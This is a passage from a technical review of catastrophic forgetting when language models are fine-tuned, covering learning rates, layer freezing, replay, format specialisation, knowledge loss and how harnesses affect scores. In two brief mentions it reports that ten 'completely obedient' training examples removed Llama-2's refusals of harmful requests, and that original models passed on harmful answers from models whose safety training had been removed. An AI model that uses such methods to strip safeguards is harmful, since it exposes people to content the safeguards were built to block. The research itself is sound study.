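| WinoGrande | 71.0 | 73.3 | 71.8 |
| **Average of the six general tests** | 65.0 | 54.3 | 63.5 |

The gentler setting scored 1.03 points lower on tool use than the harsher one, but 9.27 points higher on general ability. The tool-use test has only 97 questions, so 1.03 points is one question, and the gentler setting may not have reduced the new skill at all.

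Many small training steps seem to do less damage than a few large ones, perhaps because each gradient is only accurate close to the current weights. Joshi and colleagues used AdamW, an optimiser that moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, so the learning rate times the number of steps gives a rough upper limit on how far a weight can move. With 4,046 training examples, the gentle run took about 500 steps and the harsh one about 126. The gentle run's limit was about 80% of the harsh run's, but its general average fell by 1.4 points, compared with 10.7 for the harsh run.

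The distance the weights have moved is a poor warning sign of forgetting. Joshi and colleagues measured it in several ways during training, along with the loss on the new task, and found no noticeable difference in either between the runs that forgot badly and those that did not.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained very small models on English and then fine-tuned them on Spanish until they reached a fixed level of performance. Lowering the learning rate reduced forgetting up to a point. Beyond that, halving the rate doubled the number of training steps without further reducing forgetting.

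### Choosing settings by gain and retention

Developers usually pick the settings that score best on the new task. Joshi and colleagues argue that this is the wrong rule for a model that also has to keep its old abilities. They define two quantities,

Δ_L = (new-task accuracy after training) − (new-task accuracy before)

Δ_R = (average general accuracy after training) − (average general accuracy before)

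and choose the settings with the largest sum, Δ_L + Δ_R. An alternative rule sets a forgetting budget, such as 2 points, and picks the largest gain among the settings that stay within it.

They applied both rules to tool use, chemistry questions and US bar exam questions, trying seven learning rates with three batch sizes. The general average now covered nine kinds of test, with maths and two safety tests added. They compared ordinary SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), an on-policy method that Shenfeld's group had proposed to avoid forgetting. In SDFT, the model writes its own answer to a training question, then learns to match the next-token probabilities of a slowly updated copy of itself that has the correct answer in its prompt. All figures are in percentage points.

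| Task and method | Gain, best sum | General loss, best sum | Gain within a 2-point budget | Gain within a 3-point budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, SFT | 34.6 | 1.4 | 34.6 | 35.6 |
| Chemistry, SDFT | 37.0 | 3.2 | 31.2 | 36.0 |
| Tool use, SFT | 28.5 | 2.8 | 25.1 | 28.5 |
| Tool use, SDFT | 28.5 | 2.1 | 27.1 | 28.5 |
| Law, SFT | 23.3 | 9.9 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Law, SDFT | 26.7 | 5.4 | 8.6 | 18.5 |

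In chemistry, choosing by the new task alone would have raised SFT's score on that task by another 2.2 points and lowered its general ability by another 7.1 points. Law is the exception to the paper's optimistic conclusion, because keeping the general loss under 2 points meant giving up 16 of the 23 points SFT could gain.

The sum rule can also allow large losses on individual benchmarks, because it weighs the score on one new task against an average over nine benchmarks. When the new task was law, the SFT settings it selected lowered the MATH score by 19 points and the IFEval score by 23.

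MMLU scores alone would not have revealed any of this, since they stayed within 0.4 points of their starting value in all six runs that the sum rule selected. HellaSwag fell by at most 1.5 points in those runs. At the highest learning rate, scores fell by an average of 20 to 49 points on tests that require written replies (instructions, code, maths and safety) and by 3 to 8 points on tests with fixed answer options. TruthfulQA was a partial exception, since it has fixed options but fell by 12 points in the harsh tool-use run. The suite didn't include BoolQ.

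These results come from chemistry, tool use and law, so applying them to maths or code specialists is an inference. Zheng's Llama runs support that inference, but Ministral lost 14.6 points of general ability on maths data at a learning rate of only 5 × 10⁻⁶. One pass through MetaMathQA took about 3,100 steps, so the limit on how far the weights could move was about three times that of the tool-use runs. A low learning rate may not be enough to protect general ability when the dataset is this large.

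### Does this rescue supervised fine-tuning?

Joshi and colleagues use their results to challenge the view that on-policy training is what prevents forgetting. Their strongest evidence comes from repeating an experiment by Chen's group in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to answer MMLU questions. With the settings in that group's released code, SFT gained 9.3 points on MMLU and lost 33.0 on other tests. With a lower learning rate and a smaller batch, SFT gained 12.1 points and lost nothing on the other tests, while RL gained 12.0 and lost 1.2.

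When the new task was following instructions, gentler SFT settings reduced the loss from 25.9 points to 1.6, but also reduced the gain from 22.6 points to 18.2. RL gained 21.4 points and lost 2.0. When the 1-billion-parameter Llama was learning MMLU, RL did better on both measures, gaining 8.7 points and losing 0.1, while gentle SFT gained 6.2 and lost 2.7.

So on-policy training keeps some of its advantage. SDFT also did well over a wider range of learning rates, which matters to anyone who can do only a few runs, although it takes about 1.9 times as much computation to train. The criticism also applies less to *RL's Razor*, because its comparison already used the best trade-offs from dozens of settings. Joshi's results do undermine any comparison in which SFT had one set of settings, chosen for performance on the new task.

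Tuning for retention can take fewer benchmarks and training runs. Choosing settings by MMLU, MATH and one safety test gave the same choices as the full suite for tool use and law. A search that started with the smallest batch and lowered the learning rate whenever general performance fell by more than 2 points needed 4 runs instead of 21. It found the best SFT settings for chemistry and tool use, but its settings for law were 2.7 points worse than the best.

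### Freezing the bottom layer

The direction of an update matters as well as its size. Zheng and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on invented biographies, then on questions about some of the people, and then on questions about new people. At the start of the last stage, the changes that lowered the loss on the new questions raised it on the old ones. The first 150 steps moved the weights within nearly the same set of directions as the earlier question training and largely reversed that training's changes. Later steps moved the weights in very different directions, especially in the bottom layers, whose output feeds every layer above.

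They therefore propose freezing the bottom of the model. In their maths runs on full-size models, they froze one of about thirty layers. The table gives accuracy in per cent after one pass over MetaMathQA at the lower learning rate.

| Model | MMLU before | All layers trained | Bottom layer frozen | BoolQ before | All layers trained | Bottom layer frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 68.3 | 65.7 | 66.8 | 84.3 | 78.7 | 81.4 |
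| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3 | 73.7 | 74.1 | 83.5 | 80.6 | 81.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 65.9 | 59.2 | 62.2 | 84.7 | 60.6 | 71.6 |

Freezing one layer reduced the drop in scores on both tests by a little under half for Llama and Ministral, though Ministral still ended 13 points below its starting score on BoolQ. Qwen's scores had dropped little without freezing, and its 1.1-point improvement on BoolQ is within the margin of error.

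Freezing changed GSM8K maths scores by −0.1, +0.9 and +0.3 points for the three models, all within the noise. After training on code, it changed MMLU and BoolQ by 0.6 points or less, because those scores had hardly dropped without it. Zheng and colleagues did not run the frozen version at the higher learning rate, so it is unknown whether freezing would have prevented Llama's collapse.

Freezing more layers can make a model worse at using the new facts it is taught. In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues taught a model with 410 million parameters facts about 1,023 concepts in ten batches, and tested it on reworded questions straight after each batch. It answered about 29% correctly on average without freezing, and about 13% with three frozen layers. It still recalled more than 99% of the training questions either way, so the frozen model had learned the wording but was much worse at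 using the facts. They also acknowledge that replaying old data preserves more than freezing does.

### Mixing in other data

Replay means training on some old material alongside the new. Reynolds (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Mathematical Reasoning Finetuning through Mixed Training*, tried a basic form of replay on Flan-T5-Base, a 250-million-parameter Google model. He trained it on simple equations such as "Solve 24=1601c-1605c for c" and tested it on MultiNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

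Training on maths alone raised the maths score from 3.1% to 12.0% and lowered the MultiNLI score from 81.0% to 16.5%. Most of the fall came in the first 1,000 of about 4,600 steps, which took the MultiNLI score below 40%. Guessing among the three labels would score about 33%, so many of the final replies were probably not labels. When one training example in sixteen came from MultiNLI, the final MultiNLI score was 83.8% and the maths score was 11.7%. The 0.3-point difference in maths is too small to distinguish from zero.

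This is weaker evidence for mixing in general data than it looks. The added examples came from the same task as the test, which explains why the score rose above its starting point. Reynolds did not measure any other ability, so the model might have kept its MultiNLI performance and lost its other abilities. He also ran each condition once, and the model learned so little maths that the experiment could hardly have shown any harm from learning it.

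Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, used truly general data, which they took from the web text that their models had been pretrained on. They fine-tuned models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on raw text from twelve fields, including maths problems and code from GitHub, and varied the share of pretraining text from 0 to 5%. They measured forgetting as the rise in the model's loss on general web text, and found that it fits the formula

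L_after = L_before + A × D^β / ((1 + B*p*) × N)^α + E

where D is the number of fine-tuning tokens, N the number of parameters and *p* the share of pretraining text in the mix. The constants A, B, E, α and β are fitted separately for each field. More fine-tuning data increases forgetting, and a larger model or a larger share of pretraining text reduces it.

The constant B measures how much mixing in pretraining text helps. For maths problems it is 9,135, with α at 0.74. At *p* = 1%, 1 + B*p* is about 92, which shrinks the middle part of the formula to 92^−0.74, or about 3.5% of its size without mixing. The same calculation gives about 18% for GitHub code and 49% for Wikipedia, which already resembles the pretraining text. One per cent of general text therefore removes nearly all of the forgetting that depends on the amount of maths data. The constant E, about 0.05, remains in every field.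 Bethune and colleagues attribute it to a learning rate above the one at which pretraining ended.

Mixing in 1% pretraining text had almost no effect on how well the models learned the new field, though they needed more steps. When the new data were scarce, some pretraining text improved learning by reducing memorisation, but too much hindered learning. The main weakness is that the results are losses on raw text from small models, and these losses cannot be converted into points on MMLU or BoolQ.

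A developer who also controls pretraining can mix specialist data into pretraining instead of mixing general data into fine-tuning. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) compares ordinary models with ones whose pretraining included a small share of the specialist data. After 200 billion tokens of pretraining, both groups had about the same loss on general data. But the second group was already better at the subject when fine-tuning began, needed less adjustment and forgot less. With a 2% share, these models also scored several points higher on most tests of the subject, including a multiple-choice version of MATH. Most people who fine-tune models cannot use this method, because they start from a model that is already pretrained.

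### Replaying text that the model writes itself

Companies rarely release their pretraining data, which is an obstacle to mixing it in. Marek and colleagues get round this by having the model generate the text. They give Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that opens a document and let it continue. Among its first samples were the title of a clinical trial, a passage about the history of Cinderella and the start of a Python script. The training objective is then

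L_total = L_new + λ × KL(original model ‖ fine-tuned model)

with the KL divergence measured on the generated text. The second term penalises any change in the probabilities that the model assigns to ordinary text, and λ sets how strongly.

One replay experiment fine-tuned a model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, with and without a KL penalty, and measured its average score on MMLU, ARC Challenge and a common-sense test. Of the replay experiments, this comes closest to testing a code specialist on MMLU. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered this average, and the KL penalty prevented almost all of the loss. The penalty worked equally well with the model's own text and with public pretraining text from OLMo 3, a different model.

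Mixing in the OLMo 3 text as extra training examples caused more forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning. Marek and colleagues suggest that the model then had to learn a second new kind of text, whereas the KL penalty only discouraged it from changing. If so, Bethune's 1% rule may work only with the model's original training text, not with general text from elsewhere.

Replay requires an extra calculation on the generated text at every step, but it can save time overall because it lets the model use a high learning rate without much forgetting. How much new skill the model gives up depends on its spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a model with only 6 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, far more text than it could absorb. It could not then learn Spanish without losing English, and with a strong penalty such models failed to reach the target for Spanish. Their Verilog results measure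 how well the model predicts the next token, not whether its code would work.

*Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) describes a method that uses less compute to keep training close to what the model would already write. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. Training on answers written by a language model reduced the losses on other tasks, which the paper attributes to those answers having fewer surprising tokens. Ignoring the most surprising tokens in human-written answers worked about as well. However, those tokens may include the facts or methods the model is supposed to learn.

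### Having the original model check the answer

All these methods require control over training. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) works with finished models instead. The fine-tuned model answers the question first. The original model then receives the question, that answer without its reasoning trace, and an instruction to return the answer unchanged unless it contains a definite error or breaks a requirement of the question. No weights change, so the original model keeps all its abilities, though it may not use them.

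One test question asks for the remainder when a long polynomial is divided by x² − 1, with no capital letters in the reply. The original model used no capitals but made an arithmetic mistake. The fine-tuned model got the right remainder but broke the rule by calling it R. The two-step method gave the right remainder in lower case.

Tang and colleagues tested eight maths models, including LIMO and s1.1, and eight code models, six of them from Nvidia's OpenCodeReasoning family. The table gives average scores in per cent.

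| Test | Original model | Fine-tuned model | SFT-as-Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Maths models** | | | |
| AIME 2024 | 11.3 | 56.0 | 53.8 |
| IFEval | 71.3 | 52.7 | 69.8 |
| MGSM (labels the answer in the question's language) | 90.6 | 50.2 | 87.5 |
| **Code models** | | | |
| LiveCodeBench | 20.1 | 55.5 | 53.4 |
| IFEval | 75.0 | 45.1 | 74.8 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a passage) | 86.1 | 62.5 | 83.3 |
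| CoQA | 95.9 | 62.2 | 93.1 |
| ACPBench (yes/no planning questions) | 77.0 | 65.9 | 78.8 |

The method reduced the gains in maths by 2.2 points and in code by 2.1, but removed most of the general losses. Sending each question to whichever model suits it would be simpler, but can fall short on questions that need both models' skills. On maths problems with formatting rules, the method got both the maths and the formatting right 30.7% of the time, compared with 27.2% for always picking the better of the two models' answers, which no real system could do.

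The original model can also accept answers it should reject. Tang and colleagues repeated the test with models whose safety training other people had removed. The original models gave harmful answers to 17% of the test prompts, the altered models to 71%, and the original models to 62% when shown the altered models' answers. An instruction to accept an answer unless something is clearly wrong could let through a specialist's factual mistakes in the same way. MMLU would be a good test of this, but Tang and colleagues did not use it or BoolQ. Their nearest substitutes, SQuAD 2.0 and ACPBench, do not test stored knowledge of history or law.

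The second step adds at most 13% to the text that the maths and code models generate. But the operator has to run two models, and even an easy question goes through the slow fine-tuned model first. On SQuAD 2.0, the fine-tuned code models wrote about 10,800 tokens per question on average, and the original model then used eight to answer.

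## Why scores fall: learned answer formats, misread tasks and lost knowledge

A fine-tuned model can miss a question it used to answer correctly for three reasons. It may reply in the wrong format, such as giving a number where the question needs "yes" or "no", mistake the prompt for a different task, or have lost the knowledge that the answer requires. All three lower a benchmark score in the same way. A lower learning rate can reduce the fall, but this doesn't show which of them caused it, so researchers have had to design separate experiments to isolate each one.

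### Replies in the wrong format

Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, fine-tuned mT5 XXL, a multilingual model with 13 billion parameters, on RTE, a task where the model answers "True" if one passage follows from another and "False" if it does not. During training they also tested the model on trivia questions from TriviaQA, each with one solved example in the prompt. After 300 training steps, 90% of its trivia answers were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, so were more than 99% of its answers to prompts asking for a German translation. Asked to summarise a news story about a Grand Prix, the fine-tuned model wrote "True". Wang and colleagues call this format specialisation.

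RTE examples teach a model both which words to answer with and how to choose between them. To find out which it learns first, the researchers made a copy of the dataset with randomly shuffled labels, from which a model can learn only that the answer is always "True" or "False". They then computed the gradient, which determines how a training step changes the weights, on the same batches with real and with shuffled labels, and measured the cosine similarity between the two gradients. A similarity of 1 means that both push the weights in the same direction, and 0 means that the directions are unrelated. At the start of training the similarity was about 1, so the correct labels were teaching the model little more than random ones would have. After 400 steps it was about 0.2. By then the model was answering almost every trivia question with "True" or "False", and training had moved on to the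 meaning of the passages.

Their remedy, ProMoT, aims to store the answer format in a soft prompt, a short series of adjustable vectors placed before every input, rather than in the model. In the first stage, they freeze the model and train only the soft prompt. It should pick up the format first, and Wang and colleagues expect its small size to keep it from learning every skill the task needs. On RTE, however, a soft prompt alone scored 91.3%, so it had learned most of the task as well. In the second stage, they freeze the soft prompt and fine-tune the model with it attached. For any other task, they remove the soft prompt. The table gives scores with one solved example in the prompt, except on RTE, where it had none.

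| Test | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | ProMoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (the training task) | 47.7 | 92.1 | 92.8 |
| CB (similar to RTE) | 46.4 | 73.2 | 66.1 |
| WiC (two possible answers) | 49.7 | 50.0 | 51.4 |
| TriviaQA | 17.6 | 0.2 | 17.6 |
| Web Questions (factual questions) | 9.7 | 0.1 | 11.1 |
| English to German (BLEU) | 4.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| News summaries (Rouge-2) | 6.4 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| **Average of eight tests other than RTE** | 17.5 | 15.4 | 20.1 |

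Ordinary fine-tuning cut six of the eight scores to about zero, but the average fell by only 2.1 points because CB, which has the same answer format as RTE, rose by 27 points. ProMoT learned RTE just as well as ordinary fine-tuning and kept the trivia score intact. The order of the stages was essential. When Wang and colleagues trained the soft prompt and the model together, the trivia score was again below 1%.

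ProMoT did not always fully prevent scores from falling. After training on English-to-French translation, the TriviaQA score was 13.6%, four points below its starting level, and the summary score fell from 6.4 to 1.5. Either the soft prompt had not absorbed all of the format, or something else also lowered the scores.

A dataset with only two possible answers is an extreme case of a learned answer format. In *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained copies of Llama-2-7B on five tasks, three with fixed labels and two that required written text. Models trained on fixed labels typically failed at writing summaries or questions. Models trained to write text generally kept their scores on the label tasks, and format specialisation was less pronounced in other combinations of training and test tasks. Yang and colleagues scored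 the label tasks by comparing the probabilities of the permitted labels, so unreadable replies cannot explain why a model trained on the sentiment of Amazon reviews got worse at judging whether one sentence follows from another. However, the learning rate, 2 × 10⁻³, was a hundred times the higher rate in Zheng's maths runs and could have caused other damage.

Stronger pretraining may also make a model less dependent on one format. *Amuro and Char* (2024) compares models fine-tuned from different pretraining checkpoints. Matching the test prompt to the training format was crucial for models from early checkpoints, which could not follow instructions reliably.

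### Taking the prompt for a different task

A prompt rarely names its task outright, so a model has to infer the task from the wording and layout. The chance of a given answer can then be split into two parts:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

with the sum running over the tasks the prompt might represent. Suppose a model treats a BoolQ prompt as a reading question 95% of the time, gets 88% of those right, and otherwise fails. It scores about 84%. If maths training cuts the 95% to 30%, the score falls to about 26%, although the model reads as well as it did before.

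Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed one such explanation, the task inference hypothesis, in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024). If they are right, training on maths should make a model more likely to treat a prompt as a maths problem, especially when the prompt resembles the training data. Rewording the question to look less like that data should bring the old ability back. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites Kotha's group for the finding that a different prompt can restore lost capabilities. Changing a prompt doesn't change the weights, so any ability it restores must still have been in the model.

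Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Refine Large Language Model Fine-tuning via Instruction Vector*, tested knowledge and instruction-following separately by asking each question in two forms. In the knowledge form, the prompt is "The capital city of Japan is" and the right continuation is "Tokyo". In the instruction form, the prompt adds a numbered list of cities, and the right answer is the number beside Tokyo. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on six tasks in turn, including code and maths, and tested it on HellaSwag, ARC Challenge, the social-science part of MMLU and a common-sense test. Accuracy fell by 10.2 points in the instruction form but rose by 1.9 in the knowledge form. They scored both forms by likelihood, so the fall did not come from unreadable replies. Adding solved examples to the prompt, which normally makes the task clearer, lowered the scores by another 14.7 points on average.

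They then looked for where the model represents the task. They gave it prompts with several solved examples and recorded the average output of each attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, which usually makes the model fail, and replaced one head's output at a time with its recorded average. The ten heads whose replacement did most to restore the right answer seem to carry the task, and the sum of their averages is the instruction vector. In a test on common-sense questions without solved examples, supplying the model with this vector raised accuracy from 24% to 68%. Removing the vector from a model that scored 52% reduced accuracy to zero.

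*Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same lead author, used function vectors to repair fine-tuned models without further training. In one experiment, adding a task's vector from before fine-tuning raised HellaSwag scores by an average of 7.3 points. In another, subtracting the vector of the most recent training task raised the score from 39.5% to 49.1%, which suggests that the new task had been interfering with the old one.

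These repairs are weaker evidence than they appear. The researchers tried five layers for each repair and reported the best result, which inflates the apparent benefit. The vector can also help a model that has forgotten nothing, as it did the original model in the 2024 experiments, so a higher score after adding it does not prove that fine-tuning had suppressed knowledge of the old task. Subtracting the new task's vector is more convincing evidence because it supplies no information about the old task.

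Other results from the 2025 study also suggest that fine-tuning can make an ability inaccessible without erasing it. In one run, a model's score on an object-counting test fell to 67% of its starting value after training on two new tasks, then rose to 122% after two more. None of the training was meant to teach counting, so an erased ability would be unlikely to return.

### When the knowledge survives

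Zheng and colleagues trained a small model on invented biographies of 100,000 people. They chose each person's birthday, birth city, university, degree subject and employer at random, so that one person's details couldn't be worked out from another's. They then trained the model on questions about half of these people, and after that on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on the earlier questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

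To see what knowledge remained, they took copies of the model at many points in training, retrained each copy for one pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps recovered to nearly 100%. Copies from the end of training, more than 60,000 steps later, still recovered to 96%. The retraining could not have taught the answers to the other half, because learning that one person was born in Elk Grove doesn't help a model work out where another was born. It could only have restored the model's ability to retrieve facts it had already stored.

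The study measured the fall and the recovery differently. The 10% is the average probability of the right first token, while the 96% counts only complete, exact answers. Exact answers are the harder test, so the difference in measures does not exaggerate the recovery. The retraining was also far longer than the 150 steps that caused the collapse. Half of the old questions is about 150,000, which would take roughly 3,100 steps at the study's usual batch size.

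The argument is harder to apply to real benchmarks, because the retraining itself can teach the model. Retraining on half of MMLU's law questions might teach some of the law needed for the other half, and retraining on BoolQ would give the model practice in reading. A fair test needs a control model that never had the ability. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) includes one. Fine-tuning removed a model's ability to write stories with a plot twist, and further training restored it. The model needed fewer examples than the control model and reached a lower loss, so part of the ability must have survived.

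Keeping the retraining very short also helps distinguish recovered knowledge from newly taught knowledge, because a few examples can teach only a little. Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that presented it as a completely obedient assistant, and its rate of resisting harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%. Training on ten examples of refusals brought the rate back to about 99%. Ten refusals could hardly have taught the model which requests are harmful, so it had probably kept that knowledge.

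Palit and colleagues fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on new facts and tracked its recall of facts that it already knew and that did not appear in the fine-tuning data. When the new facts were about invented people with randomly assigned details, recall of the old facts collapsed, recovered as the model learned the new ones, and then slowly declined.

Their explanation is that the new facts have similar wording and draw their answers from the same part of the vocabulary, so early training shifts the model's internal representations of all facts, old and new, in one common direction. This shift favours the new answers over the old ones but largely preserves how the old facts are arranged relative to one another. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift starts to interfere with them too, and training partly reverses it. In a small model trained on invented biographies,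 subtracting the average shift removed the collapse and left only the slow decline.

In OLMo, subtracting the single largest direction from the change in each weight matrix restored most of the lost recall, while subtracting a random direction of the same size had no effect. Removing the largest direction adds no information about the old facts, so it cannot have taught them to the model. It also lowers recall of the new facts, but once the model had partly learned them, the edited version recalled more old facts than the unedited model did when it had learned the new facts equally well.

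Whether the old facts recovered during training depended on the data. When the new facts concerned real products and their makers, the old facts never recovered on their own, because the kind of product is a clue to the kind of manufacturer and so the common shift stayed useful. Maths training may resemble this case. Every MetaMathQA solution ends with the same phrase, so a shift towards maths-style answers would stay useful throughout training. This is a guess, because Palit and colleagues tested only facts.

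### When the knowledge goes

Fine-tuning can eventually erase stored knowledge. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules in the text they generated, but they still handled them correctly in prompts until fine-tuning had run for orders of magnitude more steps.

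The two losses depend on the learning rate η in different ways. Luo and colleagues used Adam, which, like the AdamW of Joshi's runs, moves each weight by roughly η at every step. If all the steps push a weight the same way, it moves a distance of about η*t* after *t* steps. If they push it back and forth at random, it moves only about η√*t*. To cover a distance *D* therefore takes

*t* ≈ *D* / η under a steady push, and *t* ≈ (*D* / η)² under random steps.

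The time until the models stopped using the missing rules followed the first formula, and the time until they stopped understanding those rules followed the second. Cutting the learning rate to a quarter, as Zheng and colleagues did in their Llama runs, would make the first change take 4 times as long and the second 16 times as long. If the result holds for large models, this is another reason to prefer low learning rates.

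There is some evidence from ordinary language that a model can stop using an ability before it loses it. A small bilingual model trained further on English only almost stopped writing French well before 100 steps, but its internal representation of French began to degrade only after about 100. Renewed training on French restored the language at once before that point, while relearning was much weaker afterwards. The same separation appeared only in limited cases when two code models, Qwen2.5-Coder with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, were fine-tuned towards one formatting style.

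Training on new facts can make a model lose old ones sooner. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested whether Qwen2.5-1.5B already knew the answers to factual questions by running each question 20 times with different examples in the prompt. They trained one copy on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and another on known facts only, then tested both on known facts that neither had trained on. The first copy's accuracy peaked at 93% and fell to 78% as it learned the unknown facts. The second finished at 96%. Both copies learned the same question format and task, so only the new facts can explain the difference. The larger models they tested, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

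They then tested whether new facts displace old ones because the model runs out of room, in which case any new facts would do damage and more facts would do more. They taught the model the countries of up to a million invented places. Some had realistic names, such as Bergadena, a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned both kinds of new fact perfectly, but a million realistic names lowered accuracy on the old facts by 39 points, while codes lowered it by 0 to 4 points however many there were. At 10,000 facts, realistic names lowered accuracy by 10.3 points. Replacing one piece of each name with code reduced the loss to 7.2 points, replacing two reduced it to 3.8, and using only codes reduced it to 2.1. The loss was larger the more closely the model's representations of the new names, before any fine-tuning, resembled those of real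 cities.

Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simple memory model. Each fact links a key, the representation of its subject, to an answer. When a training step writes "Bergadena is in Greece", it also raises the score of "Greece" for every other subject, in proportion to how much that subject's key overlaps with Bergadena's. If Milan's key is similar enough, "Greece" eventually overtakes "Italy". Over *M* new facts, the pressure on an old one grows with

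η √(*M* × ρ² / *d*) / *m*

where ρ² is the average squared overlap with the new keys, *d* is the number of dimensions in the representation, and *m* is the lead of the right answer before fine-tuning. Doubling the overlap has the same effect as quadrupling the number of facts. The formula predicts which facts are most at risk but not how many points a benchmark will lose.

This is the clearest evidence that fine-tuning can do more than change a model's answering habits, but the old facts may not have been erased. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that the new facts may have only damaged the model's ability to retrieve the old ones. In Palit's experiment with real products, removing one direction of the weight change restored most of the old facts that training never brought back. Kaplan's group did not try this edit or a retraining test, so the 15-point loss is an upper limit on how much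 knowledge the models lost.

The remedies also differ. Luo and colleagues delayed or prevented the slow drift by pulling the weights towards their original values. Kaplan and colleagues tried a similar pull, but their model still lost about 10 points unless the pull was strong enough to hinder learning. Penalising changes in the model's output probabilities worked better, reducing the drop from about 15 points to 2. This fits their explanation that the interference acts through the scores of competing answers, which a limit on the total movement of the weights does not target.

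### What maths and code training should do under each cause

The experiments suggest several checks on a model whose general score has fallen.

| Check | Wrong format | Misread task | Lost knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace generation scoring with likelihood scoring | Score largely returns | Score may stay low | Score stays low |
| Reword the prompt | Little change if the habit is strong | Score returns | Score stays low |
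| Retrain briefly on other questions of the same kind | Score returns | Score returns | Score stays low on facts the retraining did not cover |
| Compare BoolQ with TriviaQA | Both fall | Falls depend on the prompt | TriviaQA falls, BoolQ mostly holds |

The last row follows from the design of the tests. BoolQ supplies the facts in a passage and TriviaQA does not, so a model that had only lost facts should do badly on TriviaQA but not on BoolQ. In Zheng's harshest Llama run, scores on both tests fell sharply, so lost facts cannot be the only cause.

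If format is the cause, scores should fall early in fine-tuning, and further passes over the same data should have little added effect. Wang's model had almost completely switched to the new format after 300 steps, and one pass over MetaMathQA takes about 3,100 steps. A maths model would answer a yes/no question with worked steps and a number, and a code model would answer with a Python function. Scores on tests with fixed options would barely change, which matches Joshi and colleagues' finding that losses were concentrated in generated text.

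Biderman's results on code do not fit that prediction, because the general score kept falling through sixteen passes under likelihood scoring. A slow drift in the representations, like the one in Luo's grammar experiments, would better explain the gradual decline. A growing tendency to treat every prompt as code might also explain it better, since this would lower the probabilities of sensible answers without making any reply unreadable. Rewording the prompts or briefly retraining the damaged models would help to decide between these explanations, but Biderman and colleagues reported neither test.

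Misreading would lower scores most on test questions that look like the training data but require a different task. A BoolQ passage full of dates and totals might prompt a maths model to calculate, while one about a film might not. A code model would be more likely to misread prompts that contain lists, symbols or precise instructions. Nobody seems to have sorted a maths model's errors by how closely the questions resemble its training data, although this would need no new training.

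How much knowledge a model loses should depend on how many new facts the training data contain and how closely they resemble facts it already knows. MetaMathQA contains few new facts. Its answers follow from the numbers in the question, so the model does not need to memorise details such as James buying five packs of beef. Most programming exercises also contain few new facts, apart from details of particular software libraries. Kaplan's results therefore predict little loss of knowledge about history or law from training on either kind of data, at least over a few passes.

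Continued pretraining, by contrast, exposes a model to many new names and claims in billions of tokens of web pages and papers. The large drops in the liberal-arts scores of Alibaba's maths model are consistent with lost knowledge, although a change in how the model answers multiple-choice questions could explain part of them.

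## How the test software can create or hide a change

The prompt, reply length and scoring method set by a harness can each change a model's score even when its weights stay the same. Fine-tuning on maths or code adds to the problem because it teaches a model to reply with worked steps or a program, while many harnesses expect a single letter.

Two questions show where the test software can create or hide a change. The BoolQ question is whether the San Jose Sharks have won a Stanley Cup, and the answer in the passage is no. The MMLU question is how the 2008 financial crisis affected America's international reputation, and the correct choice, A, is that it weakened support for the American economic model.

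### Building the prompt

In 2023, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, found that its public leaderboard gave Meta's LLaMA models much lower MMLU scores than Meta had published. Its article *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares three programs for running the test: the original code from the benchmark's creators, Stanford's HELM, and the harness from the research group EleutherAI. All three ended a sample question about the financial crisis with "Answer:", but only the original code and HELM introduced it as a multiple-choice question about US foreign policy.

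BoolQ needs more rewriting, because each item is only a question, a passage and a true-or-false label. *ADD*, a code change for a small open-source harness called tlem, includes Cookize, which turns every item into a multiple-choice question with the options "A. Yes" and "B. No", followed by "Answer:". If the answer to a question is no, the correct reply is then "B". EvalScope's *indic boolq*, a translated version of the test, requires the model to write only "ANSWER:" and a letter. A model that has just been trained on maths or code may not follow either format.

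The order of the solved examples that usually come before an MMLU question can also affect accuracy. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested Qwen3-8B on the same 1,000 MMLU questions with the same five examples in five different orders. Accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. A comparison before and after fine-tuning therefore needs the same examples in the same order.

The harness must also decide whether to use the chat template. Verma scored Qwen3-14B on 1,000 MMLU questions in four ways:

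| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
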